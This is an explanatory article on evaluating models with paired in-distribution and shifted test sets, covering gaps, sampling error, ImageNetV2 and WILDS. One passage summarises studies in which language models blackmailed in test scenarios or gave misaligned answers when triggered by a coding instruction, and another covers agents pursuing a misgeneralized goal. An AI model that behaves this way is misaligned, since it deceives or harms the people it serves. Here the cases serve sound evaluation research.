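# Testing models on paired in-distribution and shifted test sets, and why one number per model misleads

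## What a paired evaluation measures

A paired evaluation tests one trained machine-learning model on two sets of examples, one from the same source as its training data and one from a different source, such as another hospital, another year or another way of taking the pictures. Researchers run both tests because many models do much worse on unfamiliar data. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a collection of ten datasets with shifts that arise in practice. For one of them, the researchers trained a tumour detector on tissue slides from several hospitals. It classified 93.2% of further slides from those hospitals correctly, but only 70.3% of slides from a hospital absent from the training data. They chose datasets on which accuracy falls a lot, so this result doesn't show how common such drops are. When the task was to name the kinds of object in a set of driving scenes, they found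 no substantial drop across changes of weather or location.

### Terms

A classifier takes an input, such as a picture, and returns a label, such as "cat". Training adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, its weights, until its labels mostly match the right ones on a large stock of examples. Statisticians treat those examples as draws from a *training distribution*: the probabilities with which each possible pair of input and label turns up when somebody collects data in that way. An *in-distribution (ID) test set* holds further draws from the same distribution, which the developers kept out of training. A *shifted test set* holds examples of the same task from a different distribution; much of the literature says "out-of-distribution" or OOD test set. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, write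 the two quantities as

$$L_{\text{id}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{\text{id}}}[\ell(f(x),y)], \qquad L_{\text{ood}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{\text{ood}}}[\ell(f(x),y)].$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $x$ an input, $y$ its correct label, $\ell$ the penalty for an answer, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over the distribution. The two expressions differ only in the distribution. If $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, each $L$ is an error rate, and accuracy is $1 - L$.

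The *gap* is ID accuracy minus shifted accuracy for the same trained model. For the tumour detector, it is 22.9 points. Some papers, such as *Leaving Reality to Imagination* (2023), subtract in the opposite order, so a drop in accuracy is negative.

Developers have to choose some things that training does not set, such as how large the network is, how much the weights change at each update and when to stop. One set of these choices is a *configuration*. Developers usually train several configurations, compare them on a *validation set*, which is a batch of examples reserved for choosing, and then measure the winner once on the *test set*. They need a separate test set because the configuration that scores best on the validation set is partly the luckiest on those examples, so its score there tends to be too high. With shifted data, the validation set can be either ID or shifted. Koh and colleagues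 supply a shifted validation set that differs from the shifted test set (for example, with photographs from other wildlife cameras). They urge developers to keep the test set for the final measurement, since using it to pick a configuration would make it part of development.

### Kinds of shift

The probability of an example factors as $p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$, where $p(x)$ is how often an input occurs and $p(y \mid x)$ is how likely each label is given that input. It also factors as $p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) classifies shifts by which factor changes, and the textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives everyday examples.

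In *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the relationship between input and label stays the same. For example, a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs might be tested on cartoons of them, with a cartoon cat still labeled as a cat.

In *label shift*, the frequencies of the labels change, but the distribution of inputs for each label stays the same. Influenza produces the same symptoms in July as in January, but far fewer people with a cough have it in July. A diagnostic program that learned the winter frequencies will diagnose influenza too often in summer.

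*Concept shift* changes the relationship between inputs and their correct labels. Americans in different regions use different names for the same soft drink, so its correct label depends on the region.

Many practical shifts are changes of mixture: the data come from several groups with distributions $P_1, P_2, \dots$, and the groups' proportions differ between the training data and later data. Koh and colleagues describe all their datasets this way, treating unseen hospitals as groups whose training share was zero. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, instead classify shifts by whether attributes go together only in the training data (for example, mostly red hearts and blue ellipses when the task is to name the shape), attribute values are rare there, or values are missing from it. They trained more than 85,000 models with 19 methods and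 found that the best method varied with the dataset and the shift. A shifted accuracy therefore measures performance under one particular shift, and a good score on cartoons is weak evidence about accuracy at a new hospital.

Gaps under concept shift are also partly unavoidable. *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a case in which every cat becomes a "dog" and every dog a "cat" while the pictures stay the same. A classifier with 95% accuracy before the change has 5% after it, and no method trained only on the old labels could have done better.

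### Why neither test is enough

An ID test set shares every quirk of how its data was collected. The same chapter describes a startup that wanted to develop a blood test for a disease of older men. It had samples from patients and took blood from university students as healthy comparisons. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet. Testing it on held-out samples from the same collection would also have given a near-perfect score.

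The method that scores higher on the ID test can also score lower on shifted data. Kumar and colleagues took networks that had already learned general visual features and adapted them to new tasks by fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, or by linear probing, which adjusts only the last layer. On average, fine-tuning had better ID accuracy (85% against 83%) but worse shifted accuracy (59% against 66%). They argue that fine-tuning changes the features along directions that the training data cover and leaves the others unchanged, so the last layer is fitted to distorted features. Probing first and then fine-tuning beat both methods on both tests, so high ID accuracy did not have to come with lower shifted accuracy.

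Tests of how language models behave have the same problem. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's work on scenarios that tempt its Claude models into misconduct such as blackmail. Training on similar scenarios lowered the measured rate of misconduct but did not improve results on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from the training scenarios. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) compares three versions of one model, trained on stories of well-behaved AI systems, on stories of badly behaved ones, or on neither. The three ranked in the expected order on multiple-choice questions close to the stories, but they did not differ significantly on average in tests where they carried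 out tasks.

Shifted accuracy alone is also misleading because it mixes general competence with resistance to the shift, and only the ID score can separate them. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compares two hypothetical models, one with accuracies of 80% ID and 75% shifted, the other with 90% and 76%. The second model's shifted accuracy is one point higher, but its accuracy drops 14 points under the shift, compared with 5 for the first.

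Sometimes a model fails on prompts that resemble its training data, and a test that uses only dissimilar prompts would miss the failure. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports on a version of GPT-4o trained first on insecure computer code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless replies. The eight standard test questions drew almost no misaligned answers, but two of them drew a substantial number when a coding instruction came first.

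### Two models and one unknown share

Suppose model A scores 95 on the in-distribution test set and 60 on the shifted one, while model B scores 90 and 75. Which model is better depends on $w$, the share of real use that is shifted. Overall accuracy is the average of the two scores weighted by how often each kind of case occurs, so A scores $95(1-w) + 60w = 95 - 35w$ and B scores $90(1-w) + 75w = 90 - 15w$.

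| Shifted share of use, w | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 90 |
| 0.10 | 91.5 | 88.5 |
| 0.25 | 86.25 | 86.25 |
| 0.50 | 77.5 | 82.5 |
| 1 | 60 | 75 |

The lines cross where $5 = 20w$, at $w = 0.25$. Model A is better below that value and B is better above it. In general, the crossing is at A's lead on ID data divided by the sum of that lead and B's lead on shifted data. In the averages from Kumar and colleagues, fine-tuning and linear probing cross at a $w$ between a fifth and a quarter, though those averages run over different datasets and no single product would face that mixture.

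Any single score implies a value of $w$, even if its author doesn't state one. Reporting ID accuracy alone sets $w$ to 0, and reporting shifted accuracy alone sets it to 1. The plain average of the two sets it to 0.5, which puts B ahead by five points. Pooling 9,000 ID items with 1,000 shifted ones sets it to 0.1, which puts A ahead by three points only because ID items were easier to collect. Reporting both accuracies lets someone who knows how the model will be used choose $w$.

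The calculation assumes that the shifted cases a model receives in use resemble those in the shifted test set. Real shifts also vary in strength, so some evaluators replace the single shifted score with a curve of scores at increasing severity or radius (the largest change to the input that the test allows).

### Small gaps and large ones

B's gap is 15 points and A's is 35, but a smaller gap does not by itself make a model better. A program that picks one of ten labels at random scores about 10% on both test sets, so its gap is about zero. *ControlledShifts* (2026), on predicting the paths of road users, makes the same point about weak predictors, whose performance drops little because it was poor before the shift. It therefore also compares each predictor with a crude reference that is given neither the map nor the surrounding traffic. *Leaving Reality to Imagination* warns that a classifier's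 gap may close while its accuracies fall.

*Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) gives a medical example of when a model with no gap between in-distribution and shifted performance is the better choice. One model predicts a disease from age alone and performs equally well however often doctors order laboratory tests. Another also uses laboratory testing, and its performance drops when doctors change how often they order tests. The age-only model is better only if testing rates fall a long way. For a wide range of smaller changes, the model with the gap performs better.

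A large gap does not prove that a model is fragile either, since the shifted items may be harder. Koh and colleagues give the example of counting wheat heads in photographs. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, so even a model trained there would score lower. Suppose a model scores 90 on its in-distribution test set and 75 on the shifted set, while a model trained on the shifted distribution scores 78 on the shifted set. Then 12 of the 15 points reflect harder items and 3 reflect the shift. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (2023) found this to be a real problem in language tasks, where large drops from in-distribution accuracy were likely to come from a harder domain. Item difficulty does not distort the comparison of A with B in the same way, because both are tested on the same items.

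### Sampling error

Each accuracy is an estimate from a finite sample. If a model gets a proportion $p$ right on $n$ independent items, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the accuracy over the whole distribution, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{p(1-p)/n}.$$

The standard error of B's 90% on 1,000 items is 0.95 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing the standard error next to every score. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, here from about 88.1% to 91.9%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items. Scores on small tests are very noisy. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, a model scoring 50% has a standard error of nearly 4 points.

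The two test sets normally contain different items, so the error in the gap between their scores is the square root of the sum of the two scores' squared errors. With 1,000 items in each set, model A's in-distribution score has an error of 0.7 points and its shifted score has an error of 1.5, so its 35-point gap has an error of about 1.7 points.

Two models tested on the same test set answer the same items, so their results can be compared item by item. This is a second sense of "paired", and the one statisticians mean. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, explains the advantage with school exams. If one pupil scores 50% on this year's paper and another scores 60% on last year's, last year's paper may have been easier. If both sat the same paper, a difference in difficulty can't explain the gap. Items that both models get right or both get wrong cancel out in the comparison.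 *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 items: both methods were right on 7, both were wrong on 4, only the new method was right on 8, and only the old one was right on 1. McNemar's test, the standard procedure here, uses only the nine items on which the methods disagree. If each disagreement were equally likely to favour either method, a split at least as uneven as eight to one would occur about 4% of the time.

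For a standard error, score each item +1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right and 0 otherwise. Write $P_b$ and $P_c$ for the proportions of +1 and −1. The average is $P_b - P_c$ and the average square is $P_b + P_c$, as *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) derives, so the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{P_b + P_c - (P_b - P_c)^2}{n}}.$$

Suppose models A and B are tested on the same 1,000 ID items, and only A is right on 60 of them and only B is right on 10. A's lead is 5 points, with a standard error of 0.82 points when calculated from the paired results and 1.17 when calculated from the two totals alone. The size of the reduction depends on how much the models tend to fail on the same items. For typical pairs of language models on HumanEval, Wang estimates that a difference must reach 11 points to be significant without pairing and 8 points with it.

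Even with the paired error, the crossing at 0.25 is uncertain. A's 5-point in-distribution lead has an error of 0.82, so the true lead could plausibly be anywhere from 3.4 to 6.6 points. If B's shifted lead is exactly 15 points, the crossing lies anywhere between 0.18 and 0.31, and a hospital that expects a quarter of its cases to be shifted can't tell which model would do better.

All these formulas assume independent items, and test sets often break that assumption. DROP, a reading test, has many questions on each passage, and a model that misreads the passage tends to miss several of them. Miller measured a standard error of 1.34 points on DROP after accounting for this grouping, compared with 0.44 from the simple formula. Such errors seem to be common. Messing (2026), cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), found that the standard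 errors from typical language-model evaluations were 40 to 60% too small. Shifted test sets are especially prone to this problem because their items often come from a few hospitals or cameras. The tumour detector's 70.3% comes from a single test hospital, and testing more slides from that hospital would reveal very little about how the detector would perform at another.

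## How the two test sets are built

Evaluators build shifted test sets in five main ways. They repeat the original data collection, hold out whole groups, re-split existing data, alter the test items, or set up cases where two rules that agreed during training give different answers. Each design keeps different things fixed, so a 10-point drop can mean different things under different designs.

### Repeating the original collection

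ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and for many years it was the standard test for image classifiers. Its makers searched sites such as Flickr for pictures of each category, then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to select the ones that matched. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues repeated the process in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They took Flickr photographs from a similar period, showed workers grids of 48 candidates with closely matching instructions, and chose ten new pictures per category. The resulting test set, ImageNetV2, uses the same source, categories and procedure as the original, but with new pictures and different workers.

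Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 points. The best classifier of the time dropped from 83% to 72%, a loss that Recht and colleagues equated with about five years of progress. They split such a drop into three parts. Write $A_S$ and $A_{S'}$ for a model's accuracy on the old and new test sets, and $A_D$ and $A_{D'}$ for its accuracy on the distributions behind them. Then

$$A_S - A_{S'} = (A_S - A_D) + (A_D - A_{D'}) + (A_{D'} - A_{S'}).$$

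The term $A_S - A_D$ is how much developers' repeated use of the old test set inflated its scores. $A_D - A_{D'}$ is the effect of the change in distribution, and $A_{D'} - A_{S'}$ is sampling error. With 10,000 new pictures, the 95% interval extends at most one percentage point either way, so sampling error can't explain the drop. Overuse of the old test set should have caused the largest drops in the newest models, since they followed the most rounds of tuning, but models with higher original accuracy lost slightly less. Recht and colleagues concluded that the distributions probably differed, despite their efforts to match them. They couldn't rule out overfitting that affected all models equally.

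### Holding out whole groups

WILDS holds out hospitals, cameras, countries or years. For its wildlife dataset, Koh and colleagues trained on photographs from more than 200 cameras and tested on those from other cameras. For satellite images, they trained on pictures from before 2013 and tested on those from 2016 onwards.

The task and the set of labels stay the same, but everything that varies between groups changes at once. A new camera has its own lighting, angle and background, and different animals walk past it. A drop in performance is therefore good evidence that a model will struggle with new groups of that kind, but it doesn't identify the cause. Earlier research suggests that hospitals' tissue slides differ mainly in how laboratories stain them, but a split by hospital can't confirm that.

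One shift can also worsen the effect of another. On the satellite images, accuracy differed between world regions only when the test images also came from later years.

### Re-splitting data to break a shortcut

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. In *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data*, Hu, Sang and colleagues (2021) used hair colour to create shortcuts. They took 9,600 photographs of faces, divided equally between men and women and among four hair colours, and trained six classifiers to label each face as male or female.

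In one split, the training faces had black or blond hair and the shifted test faces had brown or gray hair. Average accuracy fell from 97.9% on in-distribution faces to 87.8% on shifted ones. In another split, hair colour was correlated with gender in the training data, and the pairing changed in the shifted test set. Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 28.3%. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the classifiers were using hair colour to decide. In the same experiment with coloured handwritten digits, average accuracy fell from 97.6% to 0.3%.

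All the pictures come from one collection with one set of labels, which rules out a new source or new annotators as the cause of the drop. However, the design changes the training data as well as the test data, so evaluators have to train new models instead of testing finished ones. Strong artificial shortcuts also probably cause a larger drop than weaker, natural ones would. A well-known test of this kind is VQA-CP, which re-divides a set of questions about pictures so that the usual answers to each type of question differ between training and testing.

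### Changing the same items

Evaluators can also blur or rotate the ID test pictures, or add noise or artificial snow to them. The objects, the labels and the original difficulty of each picture stay the same, so a drop in performance must come from the alteration.

Using each item in both test sets also reduces sampling error, just as giving two models the same items does. Tests of language models can reuse items too. For example, the researchers who tested the retrained GPT-4o put a coding instruction before otherwise unchanged questions.

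Altering an input can remove the information needed for the answer. If a photograph is so blurred that nobody can recognise the object, a wrong answer is little evidence about the classifier. Robustness to one alteration may also fail to carry over to other shifts. Recht and colleagues also made a new test set for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, and used it to test a classifier trained to withstand tiny worst-case changes to its input. The classifier lost about as much accuracy as ordinary classifiers that had scored the same on the original test set. But Koh and colleagues mention research in which training on artificially blurred pictures improved results on photographs that really were blurry.

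### Separating two rules that agree in training

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game for testing agents, programs that learn by trial and error to take actions that earn a reward. The agent starts at the left of each level, avoids obstacles and enemies, and earns its only reward by reaching a coin at the far right. Software generates the levels, so an agent can practise on 100,000 of them and then be tested on new ones.

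If the coin is always at the right end of the level, an agent can earn the full reward by following either "go to the coin" or "go right". Testing it on more levels of the same kind can't show which rule it has learned. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level.

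Only the coin's position changed, so the researchers could distinguish two kinds of failure. An agent that dies or gets stuck lacks the skill to play, while one that gets safely to the end without the coin has kept its skill but is following the wrong rule. They call this second failure goal misgeneralization and consider it potentially more dangerous, because a capable agent pursuing a wrong goal can do more harm than an incompetent one can by accident.

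The shifted score alone can make this failure look like partial success. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13% of the shifted levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, since the coin often lies on the way. The researchers thought the 3.6-point difference might come from the trained agent's greater skill at avoiding hazards. Langosco and colleagues also calculated a baseline by making the coin invisible and counting how often an agent would hit it by chance.

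Further changes to the test set can help distinguish between other rules a model might have learned. For example, the agent might have learned to go to the wall at the end of the level, where the coin had always been. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

Sometimes neither rule is clearly wrong. In another experiment, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in its training indicated whether colour or shape mattered, so whether this is a failure depends on what the designers wanted.

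A little variety in training can remove the ambiguity. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the CoinRun results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could collect coins placed anywhere in the level.

### Harder items

A model's score can drop on the shifted set because the items are harder for any model, as with the densely planted wheat, or because more of the labels are wrong. ImageNetV2 is the best-studied example.

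Recht and colleagues recorded each picture's *selection frequency*, the share of workers who picked it as an example of its category. They then made three test sets from the same pool of candidates and removed wrongly labeled pictures by hand. The original ImageNet pictures had an average selection frequency of 0.71.

| How they chose the new pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy (points) |
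|---|---|---|
| To match the original frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| The ten highest in each category | 0.93 | +2.1 |

Choosing pictures that more workers recognised turned a 12-point drop in accuracy into a 2-point gain. "ImageNetV2" usually means the matched set, because its selection frequencies seemed closest to those of the original test set.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) argue in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the sets did not really match, because each frequency was a noisy estimate from only about ten workers. They compare this to matching a pile of coins that always land heads with a pile of fair coins. After ten flips of each coin, about one fair coin in a thousand will have landed heads every time and will seem to match the trick coins, but it will land heads only half the time in later flips.

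The same thing happens with pictures. ImageNet's photographs had already gone through a selection process, so they were typically clearer than the new candidates from Flickr. A candidate with a high measured frequency was therefore more likely to owe it to luck. In a simplified model, the true frequencies follow a $\text{Beta}(\alpha,\beta)$ distribution among the candidates and a $\text{Beta}(\alpha+1,\beta)$ distribution, which is shifted upwards, in ImageNet. With $n$ workers per picture, the frequencies in the "matched" set follow the mixture

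$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{ImageNet}} + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{candidates}}.$$

With $\alpha=\beta=2$ and ten workers, 29% of the mixture still has the distribution of the unselected candidates. Forty workers would reduce that share to 9%, but no finite number of workers would reduce it to zero.

Engstrom and colleagues measured the frequencies again with 40 workers per picture, mixing old and new pictures in the same grids. The averages were 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNetV2. They then estimated how accurate the classifiers would have been if the true frequencies had matched. This reduced the average drop in accuracy from 11.7 points (±1.0) to 3.6 (±1.5), so the mismatch in frequencies accounted for about 70% of the original drop.

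The size of the remaining drop depends on the statistical method. Reweighting the pictures by the new frequencies left a drop of 5.7 points, and two different corrections for the remaining noise gave 4.6 and 3.6, all less than half the original drop. Recht and colleagues' data also support the explanation, because the drop grew from 12 points to 14 when Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five workers per picture. The remaining 3.6 points may not all come from a harmless change of pictures. For example, ImageNet's pictures had passed the standards of two sets of workers, years apart, while the new pictures had passed only one.

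The classifiers still do worse on pictures that fewer workers recognise, so this doesn't make them robust. But the original result seemed to show that they failed on pictures practically equivalent to the old ones, and most of the drop in accuracy is no longer evidence of that.

### Wrong and incomplete labels

Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, but the standard score accepts only one answer. One wedding picture is officially labeled "picket fence", so a classifier that answers "gown" gets no credit. In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) tested 315 classifiers. If a picture had three valid labels, they scored each classifier's top three answers, and likewise for other numbers of labels. This substantially reduced the difference in scores between ImageNet and ImageNetV2. They attribute much of the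 original drop to ImageNetV2 having a higher share of pictures with several valid labels.

Wrong labels are a particular problem in test sets made of items that existing models get wrong, because this filter keeps mislabeled items as well as hard ones. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured the effect on ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures, which other researchers had relabeled. Overall, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong, compared with 61% among the 1,892 pictures that all 66 classifiers in the main analysis got wrong. The figure corresponding to that 61% on ImageNetV2 was 67%.

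If $\pi$ is the share of wrong labels before filtering, $f$ the share of all pictures that pass the filter and $c$ the share of wrongly labeled pictures that pass, then the share of wrong labels afterwards is

$$\theta = \frac{\pi c}{f}.$$

With $\pi = 11.1\%$, $f = 3.8\%$ and $\theta = 61\%$, about 21% of the wrongly labeled pictures passed the filter, compared with under 2% of the correctly labeled ones.

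Published test sets vary in how many of their labels are wrong. ImageNet-Hard consists of pictures that one model failed to classify under any of 324 crops. Guo found that 32% of those taken from ImageNet had no correct label among the accepted answers. ImageNet-A also began with pictures that a classifier got wrong, but people then selected clear photographs of single objects, and an audit found that about 10% of its labels were wrong, no worse than ImageNet. Even a high error rate doesn't always change the results much. Scoring the ImageNet part of ImageNet-Hard against the classes that people had found in each picture changed the best model's accuracy by about one point and moved the top ten models by at most two places in the ranking.

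### Testing people on both sets

One way to check whether the shifted items are harder is to give both sets to people. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020), Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues trained five people to distinguish ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Each person then labeled 1,000 pictures from ImageNet and 1,000 from ImageNetV2, shuffled together. Any valid label counted as correct, for both people and models.

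Four of the people scored 0.7 to 0.9 points lower on ImageNetV2, and one scored half a point higher. Three classifiers tested on the same pictures dropped by 5.3, 5.9 and 8.4 points. With 1,000 pictures per set, each person's difference has a standard error of about one point. People may therefore do slightly worse on ImageNetV2, but a drop as large as the classifiers' is unlikely.

The test has some weaknesses because the five people were authors of the study, and three of them had seen the pictures while preparing the list of valid labels. They waited six months before training for the test, and the two who hadn't seen the pictures had similar results, so memory probably doesn't explain the difference.

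This complicates Engstrom and colleagues' explanation. Hurried crowd workers selected the new pictures less often, but trained people who spent a median of 26 seconds on each picture were about equally accurate on both sets. The new pictures can therefore be harder for crowd workers and classifiers without being harder for a careful, trained person. The human results show that high accuracy on both sets is possible. Multiple labels seem to explain only part of the drop, because the classifiers still lost 5 to 8 points when any valid label counted.

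People can't provide this check for every task. For example, few could predict from a molecule's structure how it will behave in a laboratory test.

### Training a comparison model on shifted data

Where people can't help, a model trained on the shifted distribution can, as in the earlier example of the 15-point gap. To put that calculation in general form, write $A(P \to Q)$ for the accuracy of a model trained on distribution $P$ and tested on distribution $Q$. The gap for a model trained on the original data is then

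$$A(\text{orig}\to\text{orig}) - A(\text{orig}\to\text{shift}) = \underbrace{A(\text{orig}\to\text{orig}) - A(\text{shift}\to\text{shift})}_{\text{difference in difficulty}} + \underbrace{A(\text{shift}\to\text{shift}) - A(\text{orig}\to\text{shift})}_{\text{effect of the shift}}.$$

Comparing two models on the same items separates the effect of the shift from the difficulty of the items. The comparison is fair only if both models had similar amounts of training data, which is hard to arrange because shifted data is usually scarce. Koh and colleagues therefore describe five possible comparisons and choose among them for each WILDS dataset.

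| Comparison | Training data | Test data for the reference score | WILDS examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-to-test | Shifted | Shifted | None, for lack of data |
| Mixed-to-test | Original and shifted | Shifted | Wheat, satellite images |
| Train-to-train | Original | Original | Tumours, wildlife cameras, code |
| Average | Original | All groups together, compared with the worst groups | Online comments, product reviews |
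| Random split | Both, shuffled | Both, shuffled | Molecules |

Only test-to-test and mixed-to-test use the same test distribution for both scores. Train-to-train works well when there are many groups and the held-out ones are chosen at random, as with the cameras, because the two sets should then be about equally hard. It is less informative for the tumour detector, which has only five hospitals, and some of the detector's 22.9-point gap could come from harder slides.

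The wheat dataset shows how mixed-to-test works. The shifted photographs come from countries that are absent from the usual training data. For a comparison model, the researchers added some photographs from those countries to the training data, then tested both models on the remaining ones. The model trained in the usual way scored 49.6%, and the comparison model scored 63.3%. Dense wheat can't explain the 13.7-point difference, because the test photographs were the same. If there were three training runs of each model, the standard error from variation between runs is about 1.5 points.

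The true effect of the shift may be somewhat larger. Having to learn both kinds of field may have lowered the comparison model's score, as may its settings, which Koh and colleagues chose for accuracy on shifted data. They also had to change the test set slightly to free up photographs for training. The usual model scored 51.2% on the official test set. Subtracting that from 63.3% would give 12.1 points, but the two scores come from slightly different test sets.

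Sometimes the comparison model does no better. Koh and colleagues studied models that used records of New York police stops to predict whether a pedestrian stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon had one. Accuracy differed greatly between racial groups and locations. Training models specifically on the groups with the worst results did not reduce these differences, so a shift could not have caused them. Koh and colleagues suspected that the records were noisier for some groups, possibly because of biased policing.

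### Requirements for a valid pair

The same trained weights must be tested on both sets. If someone retrains or fine-tunes the model between the tests, the gap also includes the difference between two models. The provider of an online service can update its model without the tester noticing. Input preparation and the scoring rule must also stay the same. A comparison model helps to interpret a gap, but its score can't replace the original model's ID score, because a gap is the difference between one model's scores on the two test sets. The 13.7 points for wheat are a difference between two models, so they aren't a gap in this sense.

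Neither test set may contain examples from the training data, which is hard to guarantee for models pretrained on much of the public web. Evaluators should also avoid choosing shifted items because a model they plan to compare got them wrong. ImageNet-A began with pictures that the network ResNet-50 misclassified, so ResNet-50's poor accuracy on it is partly due to that selection.

The labels in both sets should meet the same standard. The safest method is to have the same annotators label both sets, shuffled together, without knowing which set each item comes from. If evaluators match the sets on a measured property such as selection frequency, they need new measurements to check the match, because the ones they used to choose the items will make the match look closer than it is. They also need an estimate of how hard the shifted items are, from people or from a comparison model. Without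 one, they can't tell how much of a drop in accuracy the shift caused.

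## Comparing many models: shifted accuracy against in-distribution accuracy

A gap measured on one model is hard to judge without knowing how large a gap to expect. Evaluators can estimate this by testing many models on the same two test sets. If most models with an ID accuracy of 90% score about 80% on the shifted set, a new model with the same ID accuracy that scores 85% on the shifted set is unusual.

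### Plotting the models and fitting a line

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) describes the method. Researchers train many models on data from one distribution, varying the type of model, its settings and the amount of data. They test every model on an ID test set and a shifted one, then plot each model as a point, with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and shifted accuracy on the vertical axis. A model with equal accuracy on both test sets lies on the diagonal, and most models lie below it.

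Both accuracy axes are stretched before a line is fitted, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. A rise from 50% to 51% removes one in fifty of a model's errors, while a rise from 98% to 99% removes half of them. A straight line through the raw accuracies treats the two rises alike, and it can predict accuracies above 100%. The axes can be stretched with either the logit or the probit. The *logit* of an accuracy $x$ is $\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$, the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. The *probit* is $\Phi^{-1}(x)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. Both are zero at 50% and approach minus infinity near 0% and plus infinity near 100%.

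*Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (Mania and Sra, 2020) examined 66 ImageNet classifiers on ImageNetV2, a test set made by repeating ImageNet's collection process. The worst-fitting classifier lay 4.4 points from a line fitted to the raw accuracies, but only 1 point from a line fitted after probit scaling. This matters because many claims about robustness concern differences of one or two points, which the raw line's errors would hide.

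Taori and colleagues fit the line only to *standard models*, which had the usual training data and no special measures for robustness. Write $\beta(x)$ for the shifted accuracy that the line predicts at ID accuracy $x$. The *effective robustness* of a model $f$ is its vertical distance from the line, measured in ordinary accuracy:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{id}}(f)), \qquad \operatorname{logit}\beta(x) = w\operatorname{logit}(x) + b.$$

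Suppose the fit gives $w = 1$ and $b = -\ln 2$, so the shift halves a typical model's odds of being right. The first of the two earlier hypothetical models, with 80% ID accuracy and 75% shifted accuracy, has ID odds of 4 to 1, so the line predicts shifted odds of 2 to 1, or 66.7%. Its effective robustness is $75 - 66.7 = +8.3$ points. The second, with 90% ID accuracy and 76% shifted accuracy, has ID odds of 9 to 1, so the line predicts 4.5 to 1, or 81.8%. Its effective robustness is $76 - 81.8 = -5.8$ points. If the shift instead cut typical odds to a quarter, the predictions would be 50% and 69.2%, and both models would have positive effective robustness. The measure therefore depends on which models are used to fit the line.

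On the line where the shift halves the odds of a correct answer, the gap between ID and shifted accuracy shrinks as ID accuracy rises. Models exactly on this line with ID accuracies of 60%, 80%, 90% and 98% have gaps of 17.1, 13.3, 8.2 and 1.9 points, but all four have an effective robustness of zero.

A training method can also raise effective robustness while lowering accuracy on both test sets. Taori and colleagues therefore add *relative robustness*, the change in shifted accuracy from applying the method to a given model. They consider a method useful only if its effective and relative robustness are both positive.

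### What the ImageNet models showed

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. The classifiers included 78 standard models, 86 that used some technique meant to make them robust, and 30 trained on much more data. The $r^2$ of the line fitted to the standard models is the share of the variation in rescaled shifted accuracy that the line accounts for. It was 1.00 on ImageNetV2, 0.95 on ObjectNet (photographs of objects in varied scenes), and 0.83 on a small set of video frames whose categories matched ImageNet's poorly.

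Most of the special measures barely moved models off the line on new collections of photographs. Extra training data was the main exception, but it helped only slightly and not always. On ImageNetV2, a network trained on 11,000 categories had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, several trained on a billion Instagram pictures had 1.5, and one trained on 300 million pictures had −0.23. Models trained on random subsets of ImageNet were less accurate but stayed on the line, so the quantity of data alone doesn't seem to explain the gains.

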